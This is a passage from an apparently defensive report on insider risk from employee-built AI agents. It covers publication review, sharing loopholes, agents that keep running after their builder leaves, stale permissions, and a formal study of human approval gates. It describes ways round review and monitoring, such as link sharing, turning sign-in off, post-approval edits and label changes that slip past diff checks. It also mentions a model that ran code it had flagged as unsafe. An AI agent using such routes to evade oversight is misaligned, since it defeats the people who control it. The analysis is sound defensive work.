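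A good test result means that builders can't easily break out of the platform, but a builder who wants to approve false invoices doesn't need to, because the approval tool is already inside. Only the customer knows which employees should never be able to both enter an invoice and release the payment for it, so the customer still has to write that part of the threat model. The customer can list the company's most sensitive actions and check whether any single builder could assemble an agent that completes one of them.

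Vendors play a part in this because customers can only write rules for settings the platform exposes. For example, customers can block builder credentials in Copilot Studio only because Microsoft built that control. But a vendor's test report doesn't show that a customer has turned such a control on.

### What the incidents show

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an insider building a malicious agent on an employer's platform. In several recent cases that come close, the insider reportedly used AI for advice, code or recordings, but none of these cases depended on an agent with its own authority in the company's systems.

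The most damaging case involves two brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, whose employer supplied services to the US government. The Justice Department alleged in an indictment that they set out to harm the company and its customers after it fired them in February 2025, and that they asked an AI tool for help when they didn't know the database commands they needed. The department also alleged that Muneeb deleted about 96 databases and, roughly a minute after deleting one of them, asked an AI tool how to clear system logs. It later announced that a jury had convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and of password trafficking.

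DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, describes an engineer who apparently expected to lose their job and used an AI chat tool to help write a destructive script. The script had two triggers, both set to fire when the employer closed the engineer's account. DTEX doesn't name the employer, so outsiders can't check the details. The script is still a useful comparison with an unattended agent, because it was meant to act after its author had left.

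In other cases, the alleged role of AI was smaller:

- The hospitality company Dorsia is suing a former engineer. As described in Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*, Dorsia alleges that the engineer planned a move to a rival with a company-paid Claude account and ignored the chatbot's warnings about taking confidential information.
- An advisory firm alleges that a former employee recorded confidential client meetings with an unapproved note-taking app, according to Law360's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes*.
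- Prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI employee of using chatbots to plan an offence, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026).

The lack of a confirmed case of abuse by a builder is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Workspace agents in ChatGPT are less than a year old, and investigations and trials often take longer than that. A company that caught a malicious builder might also prefer to dismiss them quietly. Defenders can say that this abuse is possible, but not yet how often it happens.

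### How common insiders are

General figures on insiders give some idea of what to expect. Verizon examined more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches from October 2024 to November 2025. Insiders were involved in 12% of them, down from 18% the year before. That share includes honest mistakes. Deliberate misuse of access, which Verizon categorises as "Privilege Misuse", accounted for 766 breaches, or between 3% and 4%. The share was 7% in the 2025 report and 8% in the 2024 report, although Verizon attributes some of the decline to changes in which organisations contribute data.

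Deliberate misuse isn't always malicious. Convenience was a motive in 60% of these breaches and money in 33%. Verizon gives the example of an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. A builder who lends out an account because colleagues are waiting for an answer has much the same motive.

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) uses a definition closer to the three kinds of builder. The DTEX-sponsored report covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations and attributes 53% to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to stolen credentials. The average negligent incident cost about $747,000, nearly the same as the average malicious one at $742,000, while incidents with stolen credentials cost about $842,000.

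Ponemon's 27% is consistent with Verizon's much lower figure. Ponemon studied only organisations that had suffered a significant insider event, and its figure is a share of insider incidents. Verizon's figure is a share of all breaches, most of which outsiders caused. Both sources suggest that carelessness and shortcuts are more common than malice, and Ponemon's cost data suggest that a careless incident costs no less than a malicious one.

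People who build agents may follow a similar pattern, with many help-desk agents for every deliberately harmful one. But neither source counts agents separately, and Verizon's data predates OpenAI's workspace agents. An agent can also increase the damage from one careless decision by repeating it for hundreds of users, so past costs may be a poor guide.

### Is this an old risk?

Many security professionals would say that these risks are not new. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Eykholt and colleagues found that many weaknesses in agents belong to classes engineers have known for years. The Australian guidance advises organisations to manage AI within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems are fundamentally IT systems.

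Service accounts, macros and scheduled scripts are three older tools that make the comparison concrete. Macros are small programs inside documents such as spreadsheets, and they usually run with the rights of whoever opens the file. Scheduled scripts run fixed commands at set times.

| Tool | Whose rights it usually has | What creating one takes | Who can direct it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service account | Its own | Usually an administrator | Programs and people with its credentials |
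| Macro | The person who opens the document | Recording or writing commands | Anyone who can open and run it |
| Scheduled script | The account it runs under | Writing code and having a place to run it | Mostly its author |
| AI agent | The user's, the builder's or its own | A description in ordinary language | Everyone in its audience, in ordinary language |

Even before AI agents, a careless administrator could give a service account too many rights, and a dismissed engineer could leave a script behind. Verizon advises organisations to pay special attention to service and machine accounts because agents will probably use them. A company that already limits those accounts' rights and knows who owns each one has done a good part of the work of securing agents.

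Insiders now need less skill, though. The Akhter indictment describes people who had access but didn't know some of the commands they wanted, and who allegedly got them from an AI tool. Any employee with a chatbot could do that, so the case is not evidence about agent platforms in particular. On an agent platform, an employee who builds an agent doesn't have to run the commands, because the employee describes a task and the agent works out which tools to use.

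An insider who can already write scripts gains less from an agent, and a skilled saboteur might well prefer a script. A script does the same thing each time, while an agent may act differently even when the prompts appear identical, according to the Australian guidance. The model might also object to a harmful task, but this is not a dependable safeguard. In one of the IBM tests, the model identified some code as possibly unsafe and ran it anyway.

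Agents are quick to build and quick to act. A service account may take days because an administrator has to create it, but a builder can finish an agent in an afternoon. Once running, the agent may take many actions before anyone looks at the first. Scripts are also fast, but most employees never wrote any. CyberScoop reports that agents' speed, combined with their direct access to company systems, makes it harder for employers to watch for malicious staff and honest mistakes.

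An agent probably differs most from a macro or a script in its reach. A macro can spread to many people, but it normally runs with each user's own rights. A script may run with strong rights, but colleagues can't usually ask it to do something its author didn't plan. An agent that runs with its builder's credentials combines strong rights with a large audience and accepts requests that nobody planned for.

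Agents are easier to track than the older tools. Administrators can list a company's Copilot Studio agents, with their owners and recent use, while a spreadsheet macro may sit unnoticed on somebody's laptop for years. A company that uses such a list may control its agents better than it ever controlled its macros.

But an agent appears on a list only after someone has built it. A programmer who wanted a service account usually had to ask an administrator, who could ask why. A builder who lends an agent their own account creates something very similar without having to ask an administrator.

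## Review before an agent is published

A company can require someone other than the builder to question and approve an agent before colleagues can use it. Publication is a sensible time for this review because the agent has usually served only its builder until then, and the reviewer has a finished design to examine. Some platforms hold each new agent until a reviewer decides, while others only restrict who may publish or warn the builder about risky settings.

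### A review queue, step by step

Reltio sells software for combining and managing a company's data. Its Agent Builder feature lets customers' staff make agents that work with that data. *Build Custom AI Agents with Trusted Context* (Brams-Miller, 2026) calls the review before an agent is published a "maker-checker model", in which one person builds the agent and another approves it.

Suppose an employee wants an agent that looks for duplicate customer records and suggests which ones to merge. Reltio's *Create, test, and submit an agent for review* covers the employee's part of the process, and Reltio's *Review and act on a publish request* covers the approver's:

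1. The author writes the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and selects its tools from a catalogue the company has approved. The agent cannot call a tool the author didn't select.
2. The author tries out the agent in a test panel, which shows the tools it called, and submits it. Nobody can edit the draft while it is under review.
3. Software scans the system prompt. If the scan finds a violation, Reltio blocks the request before it reaches an approver and notifies the author.
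4. An approver opens the request and sees the agent's description, its full system prompt, its tools and the scan result. The approver can run the agent before deciding, but doesn't have to.
5. The approver either rejects the agent and gives a reason, or approves it. On approval, Reltio releases a fixed version that nobody can edit, and records who approved it.

For the duplicates agent, the list of tools is probably the most useful thing the approver sees. An agent that only suggests merges doesn't need a tool that carries them out, and the approver can spot the extra tool without predicting what the model will do. The approver also doesn't have to work out whose account each tool uses, because Reltio's agents use the rights of the person running them, according to Brams-Miller. In June 2026, however, approval made an agent available to every user in the customer's part of the system, and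 Reltio was still planning controls over who could see which agents.

The automatic scan checks much less than the approver can. According to Reltio's *System prompt security scan*, it covers the text of the system prompt and returns "pass" or "blocked". Brams-Miller says the scan looks for problems including policy violations, prompt injection (text meant to hijack a model's instructions) and inappropriate content. A politely worded prompt that told the agent to merge the wrong customers' records would presumably pass. Reltio doesn't scan the prompt again during later conversations, but this matters little because the published prompt cannot change.

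It is less clear whether the author and the approver must be different people. Brams-Miller writes that the platform enforces the separation. But Reltio's *Assign Agent Builder roles to users* says that an administrator can give one person both roles, and that this person can then create and approve agents. Both accounts could be right if Reltio lets such a person approve other people's agents but not their own. A customer can check by giving a test user both roles and having that user try to approve their own agent, but it is safer never to give one person both roles.

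### Who decides on other platforms

| Platform | Who decides whether to publish a particular agent | Who can publish without a reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reltio | An approver | Possibly someone who holds both roles |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | The agent's owner, if their role allows publishing | Anyone with the right to publish |
| Copilot Studio | An administrator, if the company has turned approval on | Any builder, if it hasn't |
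| Glean | A moderator, if the company's settings require one | Agent Creators, moderators and administrators |

OpenAI lets ChatGPT administrators grant separate rights to run agents, build them, publish them in the company directory, and publish them with agent-owned connections. A company could let every analyst build agents, let only team leaders publish them, and reserve agent-owned connections for a few trained people. But these rights depend on the person, so a team leader who may publish with agent-owned connections can publish an agent that reads salaries as easily as one that books meeting rooms. If the company wants a second person to review the salary agent, it has to arrange that itself.

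The Microsoft 365 administration site has an approval workflow for agents. According to Microsoft's *Configure Agent Publishing and Deployment Controls*, it shows the administrator the agent's description, data sources, custom actions and requested permissions. It distinguishes permissions the agent uses on behalf of a signed-in person from those it can use with no person present. A reviewer short of time could start with the second group. When administrators activate an agent, they can also choose its audience, from a few named users to everyone.

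Glean lets a company require approval for every shared agent, only for agents shared with the whole company, or for none. When approval is required, the builder writes a short message about the change and a moderator decides whether to approve it. According to Glean's *Review and publish changes to shared agents*, people with the Agent Creator role are exempt and can publish any agent they can edit, even to the whole company. An administrator who gives that role to keen builders may exempt the people who build most of the agents. Ordinary members can create agents by default, so few of them need the role.

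Glean also lets a company appoint moderators for particular departments. *Governance posture*, from GitLab, a software company that uses both Glean and Claude, notes that Glean's default permissions apply to the whole organisation, so they can't allow marketing to publish while stopping sales. To treat the two differently, a company needs departmental moderators. A moderator in finance is also more likely than a central administrator to know which duties the department assigns to different people, but may find it awkward to refuse a close colleague.

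### Warnings and blocks

Copilot Studio runs an automatic security scan and warns builders before they publish. Microsoft lists three changes that trigger a warning: turning off sign-in, choosing builder credentials and sharing the agent with the entire organisation. These are well chosen, since each can give people access they wouldn't otherwise have. But the builder can still publish after seeing the warning.

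In *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, Duffy (2026) describes a case where Copilot warned that publishing would use Duffy's own credentials and asked if that was all right. Duffy wanted that and said yes. This happened before the option to share the ServiceNow connection seemed to disappear. The warning would have helped a builder who hadn't realised what they were sharing, but it gave Duffy no new information.

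Microsoft has been working on a stronger control called safe-sharing enforcement. A notice republished by itelio gives 24 July 2026 as the public preview date. The control is meant to stop builders from sharing agents that rely on "unsafe identities", such as builder credentials not intended for reuse, and it applies when they design, publish or share an agent. It could be less disruptive than blocking builder credentials altogether, because Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) says builders would still be able to build and refine agents within approved limits. The finance analyst might keep a private invoice agent that used the analyst's own account, and lose only the ability to share it. The notice doesn't explain how Microsoft decides which credentials are unsafe to reuse.

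Microsoft planned to make the control generally available in September 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no public confirmation that it did so. Customers should not rely on the control until they have seen it block a test agent.

Data policies can already block some risks outright. By default, every Copilot Studio builder can use every connector, but administrators can forbid particular ones. According to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*, agents that violate a new policy fail either at publication or when they run. Administrators can also stop builders from publishing agents that send web requests, or allow such requests only to chosen addresses. A policy can break useful agents already running, so administrators should check which agents it would affect before turning it on.

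### Sharing that avoids the review

A review of the company directory misses agents that are shared with colleagues in other ways. In ChatGPT, the right to publish applies to the directory, and sharing by link is a separate option. OpenAI writes that builders can share by link and can publish "where permitted", which suggests that sharing by link doesn't require the right to publish. If so, an analyst who is allowed to build agents but not publish them could still post a link that anyone in the company can use. Administrators can test this by sharing a harmless agent from an account without the right to publish. If the link works, they can limit the right to build agents to people they would also trust to share them.

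Microsoft 365 Copilot's simpler agent-building tool has a similar gap. A builder can submit an agent to the company's catalogue, where an administrator reviews it, or share a link to it with the whole organisation. Since October 2025, administrators have been able to restrict who may share such links. According to itelio's *Org-Wide Sharing Control for Agents Built in Copilot Studio lite*, they can allow everyone, nobody or selected people, and the default is everyone. If an agent already breaks the rule, its builder cannot update it until they change how it is shared.

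With Copilot Studio's sharing limits, a company can stop builders from sharing agents with groups and can cap the number of people who may use an agent. The cap is available only if the company also forbids sharing with groups, since otherwise a builder could add hundreds of people at once. Microsoft notes that the limits apply only to agents that require sign-in. A builder can therefore avoid them by turning sign-in off, so a company that relies on the limits should also forbid agents without sign-in.

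New sharing limits also don't remove existing access. Microsoft enforces them when someone tries to share an agent, so people who could already use it still can. According to Glean's *Sharing and permissions*, tightening a limit there also leaves existing shares unchanged. After lowering a limit, an administrator has to review the agents that people have already shared.

When a Glean user shares a chat about an agent, Glean preselects an option to share the agent too, if the sharing rules allow it. A user who is thinking only about the chat may share the agent by accident.

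In Google's Gemini Enterprise, administrators instead review requests to share an agent. Google Cloud's *Share a chat agent* describes how an administrator sees the people and groups a builder wants to add, can change that list, and then approves or denies the request. The administrator can therefore consider the audience, which matters because an agent that is harmless when shared with six accountants may cause harm when shared with 400 staff.

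### Versions changed after approval

An agent can change after it is approved. Because any editor of a ChatGPT agent can publish a new version, the metrics agent a manager checked in March could have different instructions in April. The owner can restore the old version only after somebody notices the problem, so the company's best protection is to keep the list of editors short.

Microsoft treats approval of updates as a separate control from approval of new agents. If a company turns on approval only for new agents, an editor could submit a modest agent, wait for approval and then add a data source without another review. With update approval turned on, the new version goes through the same review as the first. Reltio has this control built in. Its *Agent states in Agent Builder* explains that any change to a published agent creates a new draft, and the old version stays in use until an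 approver accepts the new one.

Reviewers can check an update faster if they can see what changed. For agents that run in Glean's Auto mode, the moderator gets a summary comparing the new version with the live one. But Glean's *Agents draft and version* states that Glean keeps no versions of changes to permissions, sharing settings or publishing options. If a builder reworded one instruction and also expanded the audience from six people to the whole company, the summary could show the rewording, but the moderator would have no earlier version of the sharing settings to compare.

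If a company requires approval only for company-wide agents, a builder could publish an agent to six people without approval and share it with everyone afterwards. Glean describes approval as a condition for publishing changes, and it isn't clear whether sharing an agent more widely would trigger it. Editors can also change an agent's permissions, so the person who shares it more widely may not be the agent's owner. Glean's *Manage agent access* explains that administrators can cap sharing at the builder's own department. Before lifting the cap, they can test whether wider sharing triggers approval.

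Reltio requires an agent that will process large sets of records in the background to pass an eligibility check before its author submits it. If the author then changes the prompt or the tools, the result lapses and the author has to run the check again. A company could make its own approvals lapse in the same way, including when a builder adds a schedule to an agent that had none.

### What a reviewer cannot foresee

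Even a careful reviewer sees only an agent's instructions and perhaps a few test answers, but users will later send it thousands of requests in their own words. If the agent runs with each user's access rights, the reviewer also tests it only with their own access, which may differ from a clerk's or a director's.

There is no complete remedy, but the reviewer can list the agent's tools, find out which account each one uses, and consider the worst thing that this combination permits. This is easier than predicting what people will request. For the invoice agent, the worst case is that 400 people can approve payments, and the reviewer can refuse to publish it for that reason without predicting how the model will behave.

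Administrators can also set limits that apply even when a reviewer misses something. In ChatGPT, they can set constraints for the whole workspace, similar to those a builder can write for one agent. If an administrator restricted all outgoing email to approved domains, reviewers would have one less thing to check in each agent.

### The argument for controlling publication

In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) argue that security should govern publication more than writing. They study dataspaces, where organisations share data under contracts that software can read and enforce. An AI agent can draft the policy in such a contract, which may then bind other AI agents.

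A bad draft does no harm until someone publishes it. Software then enforces it, and it may grant access that nobody intended or remove a safeguard. Lee and Lee examined four systems that use language models to write policies and similar documents. The systems' developers had measured the quality of the output, but none of their evaluations included a step where someone decided whether to use it.

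Lee and Lee define the author of a policy as whoever makes it binding, regardless of who wrote it. In their design, an agent may write a draft, but only a person may approve it. The publishing system requires an approval tied to a hash of the exact draft, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Each approval works once and soon expires.

They state the guarantee formally. Let M be the published policies and Σ the set of actions open to the agent. Suppose that:

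- publishing is not in Σ
- publishing requires an approval
- no sequence of actions from Σ can produce an approval
- every agreement uses the policy that the data's provider has stored

Then no sequence of the agent's actions can change M, a result Lee and Lee call "shallow by design" because it follows directly from taking away the agent's power to publish. The agent can still affect M indirectly by writing something harmful that a person approves.

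Lee and Lee tested how easily that could happen by making 90 single edits to a sample agreement about certificates of origin, the trade documents that record where goods were made. They calculated the effect of each edit on 344,512 possible requests. Seventy-five of the edits changed who could do what or weakened a duty, such as the duty to anonymise data.

Six of the 75 did so without changing the policy's text. The policy protected any field labelled as an identity, and each of these edits gave one such field a less sensitive label. Relabelling the consignee, the party receiving the goods, as a public trade fact made 80 requests permissible that the system had refused. An automatic check that compared only the policy's text passed all six edits because the text had not changed. A second version, which treated any change of label as a change to the policy, flagged them all.

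The exact wording of the check also mattered. Of the 69 edits to the policy's text that had an effect, the check missed 33 when Lee and Lee applied its conditions literally. When they read the conditions more broadly, it missed none but also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect.

These results show which edits would reach a reviewer for closer inspection, but not whether the reviewer would catch them. Lee and Lee note that the best-known attempt to measure this in software development tested maintainers who hadn't agreed to take part, and that its authors withdrew it.

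Much of the argument carries over to workplace agents. Publishing an agent lets other people use its authority, and an approval should cover one exact version, as it does at Reltio. The six relabelling edits also have close counterparts, such as the promotion that widened the invoice agent's access. Someone might also put confidential files in a connected folder. In either case the agent's definition stays the same, so a reviewer comparing two versions would see no difference. Lee and Lee didn't test workplace agents, but this kind of failure doesn't depend on anything specific to trade documents.

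The guarantee applies less well to agents built by staff. Lee and Lee assume that the author is an AI agent that cannot publish and that the approver is honest. But a staff builder is often allowed to publish, and two employees can agree to approve each other's agents. Lee and Lee could also calculate a policy's effect on every request in their model, whereas nobody can list every request that 400 people might type to an invoice agent.

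Unpublished workplace agents can also do harm. A payments manager who builds a private agent to approve false invoices has no need to share it, so it would never go through a review at publication.

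## Agents that keep running without their builder

The payments manager's private agent could also keep approving invoices while the manager is on holiday. Persistence is an agent's ability to keep acting after its builder has stopped working with it. People often build agents for this ability, for example to avoid starting the Friday metrics report by hand. But access granted for one purpose can then stay in use long after anyone last thought about it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability in AI, points out that an agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it. If the sales team stopped reading the metrics report, the agent would still query the database every Friday.

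### What starts an agent when nobody is watching

A schedule starts an agent at set times until someone removes the schedule or the agent. In ChatGPT, the builder chooses a channel and a frequency, and can also add instructions to the schedule itself. A reviewer should read those too, because they may include tasks that aren't in the agent's main instructions.

An event trigger starts an agent when something happens in another system. In Slack, a ChatGPT agent can respond to every message in a channel or only to messages that mention it. If it responds to every message, colleagues start runs by talking to each other. These runs stop if the owner disconnects the channel or moves the agent to a different Slack workspace, which removes its old channels.

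Other software can also start an agent. OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs* describes how a program sends text to a published agent, along with an access token that proves the program may start it. The program can also send a label that makes the agent continue an earlier conversation. OpenAI suggests using such calls to process procurement and approval requests. These calls work as long as the calling program keeps running, the agent stays published and the token remains valid.

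According to OpenAI's *Authenticate with Workspace Agent access tokens*, the token works only with the programming interface for workspace agents. That limits what a thief could do with the token directly, but the agent it starts still has its own connections. A token that can start the invoice agent therefore needs about as much protection as the agent's own access to the finance system. The interface doesn't return the agent's answer, so a stolen token is probably more useful for making an agent act than for reading data.

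OpenAI's guide to these tokens does not state how long they last. Users create tokens for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the same administration page. OpenAI's *Access tokens* recommends that Codex tokens expire after, for example, 7, 30, 60 or 90 days, but users can choose "No expiration". Each Codex token represents the person who created it. OpenAI warns that a long-lived token can stay active after the work it was created for has changed.

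An agent's memory carries information from one run into later ones, though it doesn't start a run. OpenAI keeps a ChatGPT agent's memory separate for each user, but in Slack the agent has one memory per channel. Something one person tells the agent in a channel could therefore affect its answer to another person there weeks later.

### Why unattended runs need stored access

An agent scheduled to start at seven on a Friday morning cannot ask anyone to sign in, so someone has to set up its access beforehand and the platform has to store it. The same problem can arise when people are present. OpenAI says Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in, so agents there need shared connections.

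Builders who want an agent to keep running therefore have a reason to give it lasting access. Glean's *Agent identity* says that relying on users' tokens hampers long-running agents because the tokens expire. Glean addresses this by letting an agent use a service account whose permissions an administrator sets.

An agent with lasting access also uses it more often than a person would. If the invoice agent ran every hour, it would use its connection to the finance system 8,760 times a year, mostly with nobody watching. A person signing in to check an invoice would use the same rights for a few minutes.

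A service account with narrow rights is usually safer than the builder's own account, but it can easily stay active after it is no longer needed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that companies that treat agents as service accounts take on the worst properties of those accounts, including long-lived credentials and permissions that nobody reviews. An agent that uses the builder's credentials should at least lose its access to the finance system when the company closes the builder's account there, whereas a service account is not tied to any employee's departure.

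Scheduled agents don't have to run on their builder's credentials. Glean's *Schedule triggers* explains that each user sets their own schedule, and the agent runs with that user's rights. If 40 people wanted the metrics report, each would have a separate run, and someone who couldn't open the sales database would not get its figures this way. The platform still needs access in advance, but each user grants only their own access, and only for the runs they scheduled.

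This arrangement suits a personal report better than a job that should run once for the whole team, such as closing duplicate tickets. Glean also limits each user to ten active background agents unless the customer asks for more. For shared jobs, Glean offers the independent agents that use service accounts. These are still in beta, and Glean tells customers to name an owner for each one before setting it up.

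### Edits that leave a Glean subscription running

A user who subscribes to a Glean agent agrees once to have it run on an ongoing basis, but people with edit rights can keep changing the agent. Glean pauses subscriptions after some changes, and each subscriber then has to reactivate the agent. The rules differ between Auto mode, where agents work autonomously, and Workflow mode, where agents follow steps the builder sets.

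| Change to the agent | Existing subscriptions |
| --- | --- |
| Editing the description or default value of an input field | Continue |
| Switching an Auto mode agent between "On a schedule" and "Manually run" | Continue |
| Adding an input field to an Auto mode agent set to "Manually run" | Continue |
| Switching an Auto mode agent between a form and a chat message, with the schedule still on | Continue |
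| Changing which event starts an agent, or the conditions for it | Continue with the new trigger |
| Adding or renaming a required field in Workflow mode | Pause |
| Turning off scheduling in Workflow mode, or converting the agent to an event trigger or a call from other software | Pause |
| Adding or changing a required input on an agent that events start, or giving it a different type of trigger | Pause |
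| Removing a user's access, or deactivating the agent | Pause |

Neither of Glean's lists includes changes to the agent's instructions or tools. Subscriptions probably continue after such changes, since Glean says that routine edits don't interrupt them. The rules seem to be based on whether the next run can technically work, and a new instruction doesn't leave a gap in the saved inputs the way a new required field does. But a new instruction may matter far more to a subscriber than a renamed field, because the agent will follow it with the subscriber's rights.

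Glean emails subscribers about changes to an agent even when their subscriptions stay active. Subscribers who read the email can object, but the agent keeps running whether or not they reply. A company that wants renewed consent could have builders publish a separate agent whenever they add a powerful tool, so that people have to subscribe again.

A builder who switches an Auto mode agent to "Manually run" might reasonably expect it to stop running by itself, but existing schedules continue. Users whom an administrator has given access to scheduling can also schedule an Auto mode agent that its builder never meant to run on a schedule. A reviewer who sees "Manually run" in the settings therefore still has to check for subscriptions.

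Editors can also change the event that starts an agent. Glean applies the new trigger to every subscription without asking subscribers to reactivate. If a subscriber cannot access the source that the new trigger watches, Glean pauses that person's subscription and emails them. This protects the source's data, but the other subscribers may not want their agent to react to the new event.

### Confirmation prompts when nobody can answer

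A builder who wants a scheduled agent to finish its work has good reason to switch ChatGPT's confirmation setting from "Always ask", the default, to "Never ask". For some apps, OpenAI also offers a custom setting for particular actions, which is usually better. With it, the metrics agent could post its report without confirmation but still need confirmation to delete anything.

In Glean, an action that still requires confirmation cannot complete in a scheduled run without a way to approve it. Glean emails the user instead of silently skipping the step. Read-only tools normally run without confirmation, so an agent could read an entire customer list and trigger a prompt only when it tried to send the list somewhere.

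On Glean, an agent can use a write tool, meaning one that can change something, without confirmation only if an administrator and the agent's builder both allow it. Glean says the administrator explicitly chooses which write tools are eligible. The builder then has to turn confirmation off for the tool in that agent.

Glean now makes new custom actions and write tools from newly connected MCP servers eligible to run without confirmation unless an administrator decides otherwise. Confirmation stays on until the agent's builder turns it off. That is the only default protection left for these tools, and it helps against carelessness but not against a malicious builder. Administrators can mark sensitive tools as ineligible, but Glean notes that changing an administrator's default doesn't update existing agents, so someone has to check those separately.

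The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend that system designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. On a platform where any employee can build agents, the designer may be the person whose judgement needs checking, so it makes sense for administrators to decide when actions such as releasing payments need approval.

For write tools that do run unattended, Glean recommends fixing the destination in advance, such as one specific Slack channel. An instruction to email everyone in a thread is riskier, because anyone who joins the thread becomes a recipient. Glean also advises capping how many items an agent can change in one run. If the duplicates agent could merge no more than 20 customer records per run, a bad instruction would do less damage before somebody noticed.

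### Permissions checked once and then reused

Access can also persist when software checks a permission once and saves the answer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit "a stale 'allow' decision".

In their example, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on saved approvals, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request. Because the organisation has not separated its agents well, the attacker also reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

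An insider could benefit from the same weakness without attacking anything. Suppose the finance analyst moves to marketing and loses the right to read invoices. If the invoice agent relies on an approval saved before the move, it can keep reading invoices for the analyst.

The agencies recommend checking identity and permission centrally on every request, and replacing long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete. Glean's scheduled agents already check access each time they run. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes giving each agent an identity document that is valid for only minutes. The agent would also hold a token listing the person it acts for, the task, the permitted tools and destinations, a budget and an expiry time.

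Rechecking permissions helps only if someone has updated them. If nobody removed the analyst's access to invoices after the move to marketing, the finance system would still grant the agent access at every check.

### When the builder leaves

Closing a departing employee's account doesn't necessarily stop that person's agents. On Langdock, another platform for company agents, an agent keeps working normally for its users after the owner's account is gone, but nobody can edit it until it has a new owner. This is convenient for colleagues who depend on the agent, but it also preserves any bad instructions the owner left behind.

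ChatGPT revokes a departing member's own access immediately. OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace* says that the person's projects and custom GPTs pass to a workspace owner. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* adds that ChatGPT marks those GPTs as unassigned for review. Neither article describes these steps for workspace agents or states whether the agents' schedules continue. Administrators can find out by removing a test account that owns a harmless scheduled agent.

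Gumloop, an automation platform, is stricter. Its *What Happens to Existing Triggers When I Change an Agent Collaborator's Role?* explains that removing a person from an agent's sharing list immediately deletes that person's trigger if they have no other access to the agent. This may also stop a useful report on the day its author leaves. Deactivating triggers by hand has a smaller effect. According to Gumloop's *Stop a scheduled trigger*, the agent and its connectors remain intact even if every trigger is deactivated, so anyone who can reactivate a trigger can restart the agent.

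Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) introduced a "Missing an Owner" view, where administrators can find agents whose builders have left. Administrators can now block such agents, delete some kinds, or assign a new owner. Microsoft says that blocking an agent built in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry affects its availability only in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Microsoft (2025) had earlier told a customer on its community site that a SharePoint agent approved by a site's owners remains active when its builder leaves.

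Transferring an agent to a new owner doesn't always end the previous owner's access. In Microsoft's system, the previous owner loses all access. Glean makes the previous owner an editor, who can keep changing the agent until someone separately removes that right. This matters most when people change departments, because their Glean accounts stay open.

In the table below, the builder's account means the one on the agent platform, unless another system is named.

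| What persists | What keeps it going | What ends it | Is disabling the builder's account enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule | The saved timetable and an active agent | Removing the schedule, or deactivating or deleting the agent | On Gumloop, yes, if the builder also loses access to the agent. On Glean, colleagues' own schedules probably continue. OpenAI doesn't say for ChatGPT |
| Event trigger | The trigger and the channel or source it watches | Removing the trigger or disconnecting the source | Not reliably; check each trigger |
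| Calls from other programs | A valid token, a published agent and the calling program | Revoking the token, letting it expire or unpublishing the agent | OpenAI doesn't say; revoke the token too |
| Stored connection | The account behind it and a token that the platform can use or renew | Revoking the connection, or disabling the account behind it | Usually not; the builder's account in the connected system matters, and a service account is unaffected |
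| Memory | Storage for a user or a channel | Deleting the memory | Probably not, for a Slack channel's memory |
| Agent without an owner | The platform keeps it available | Deleting it, or blocking it wherever people can use it | No on Langdock; elsewhere it depends on the platform |

If a company uses single sign-on, disabling a person's central account may block them from both the agent platform and the connected systems. But tokens those systems have already issued may still work until they expire or someone revokes them.

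### How common abandoned agents are

There appears to be no sound measurement of how many company agents are orphaned (without an active owner) or dormant (not run for a long time). The closest evidence is the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), which reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. Only 21% of respondents reported a formal process for retiring agents, and 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year.

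Those figures count organisations rather than agents, so an organisation with one forgotten agent counts the same as one with 500. An unknown agent may also have an owner who uses it every day. Token Security, which sells products for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. *Who Can Say No?* advises treating the results as rough.

The survey is more useful for showing where companies put their effort. Token Security (2026) reports that 68% of organisations review permissions periodically and 52% have a defined process for creating agents, both much more common than a process for retiring agents. That gap is plausible because somebody usually wants a new agent working, while few people have a reason to spend time shutting down an old one.

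A company can measure its own agents more reliably. OpenAI's analytics show how many times each ChatGPT agent has run and how many people have used it, so the company can compare the two numbers. An agent with no recent runs is dormant, although its connections may still work. A search for dormant agents would miss an agent with hundreds of runs and hardly any users, which may be preparing a scheduled report that nobody reads.

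### Expiry, review and checks when staff leave

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a register of agents. Each entry names an owner, who describes the agent's purpose in one line, and the agent gets only the permissions it needs for that purpose. Each agent stops running on a set expiry date unless someone renews it, so a forgotten agent would lose its access. A useful agent may stop at an awkward time, such as the last day of the financial quarter, so owners need a warning beforehand.

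An expiry date stops an agent left running through carelessness, but a malicious owner can renew it. If the agent can approve payments or read salaries, a second person should have to agree to the renewal. Similarly, the Five Eyes agencies recommend that whenever an agent passes on authority, the delegation have an explicit expiry timer and a record of who granted it.

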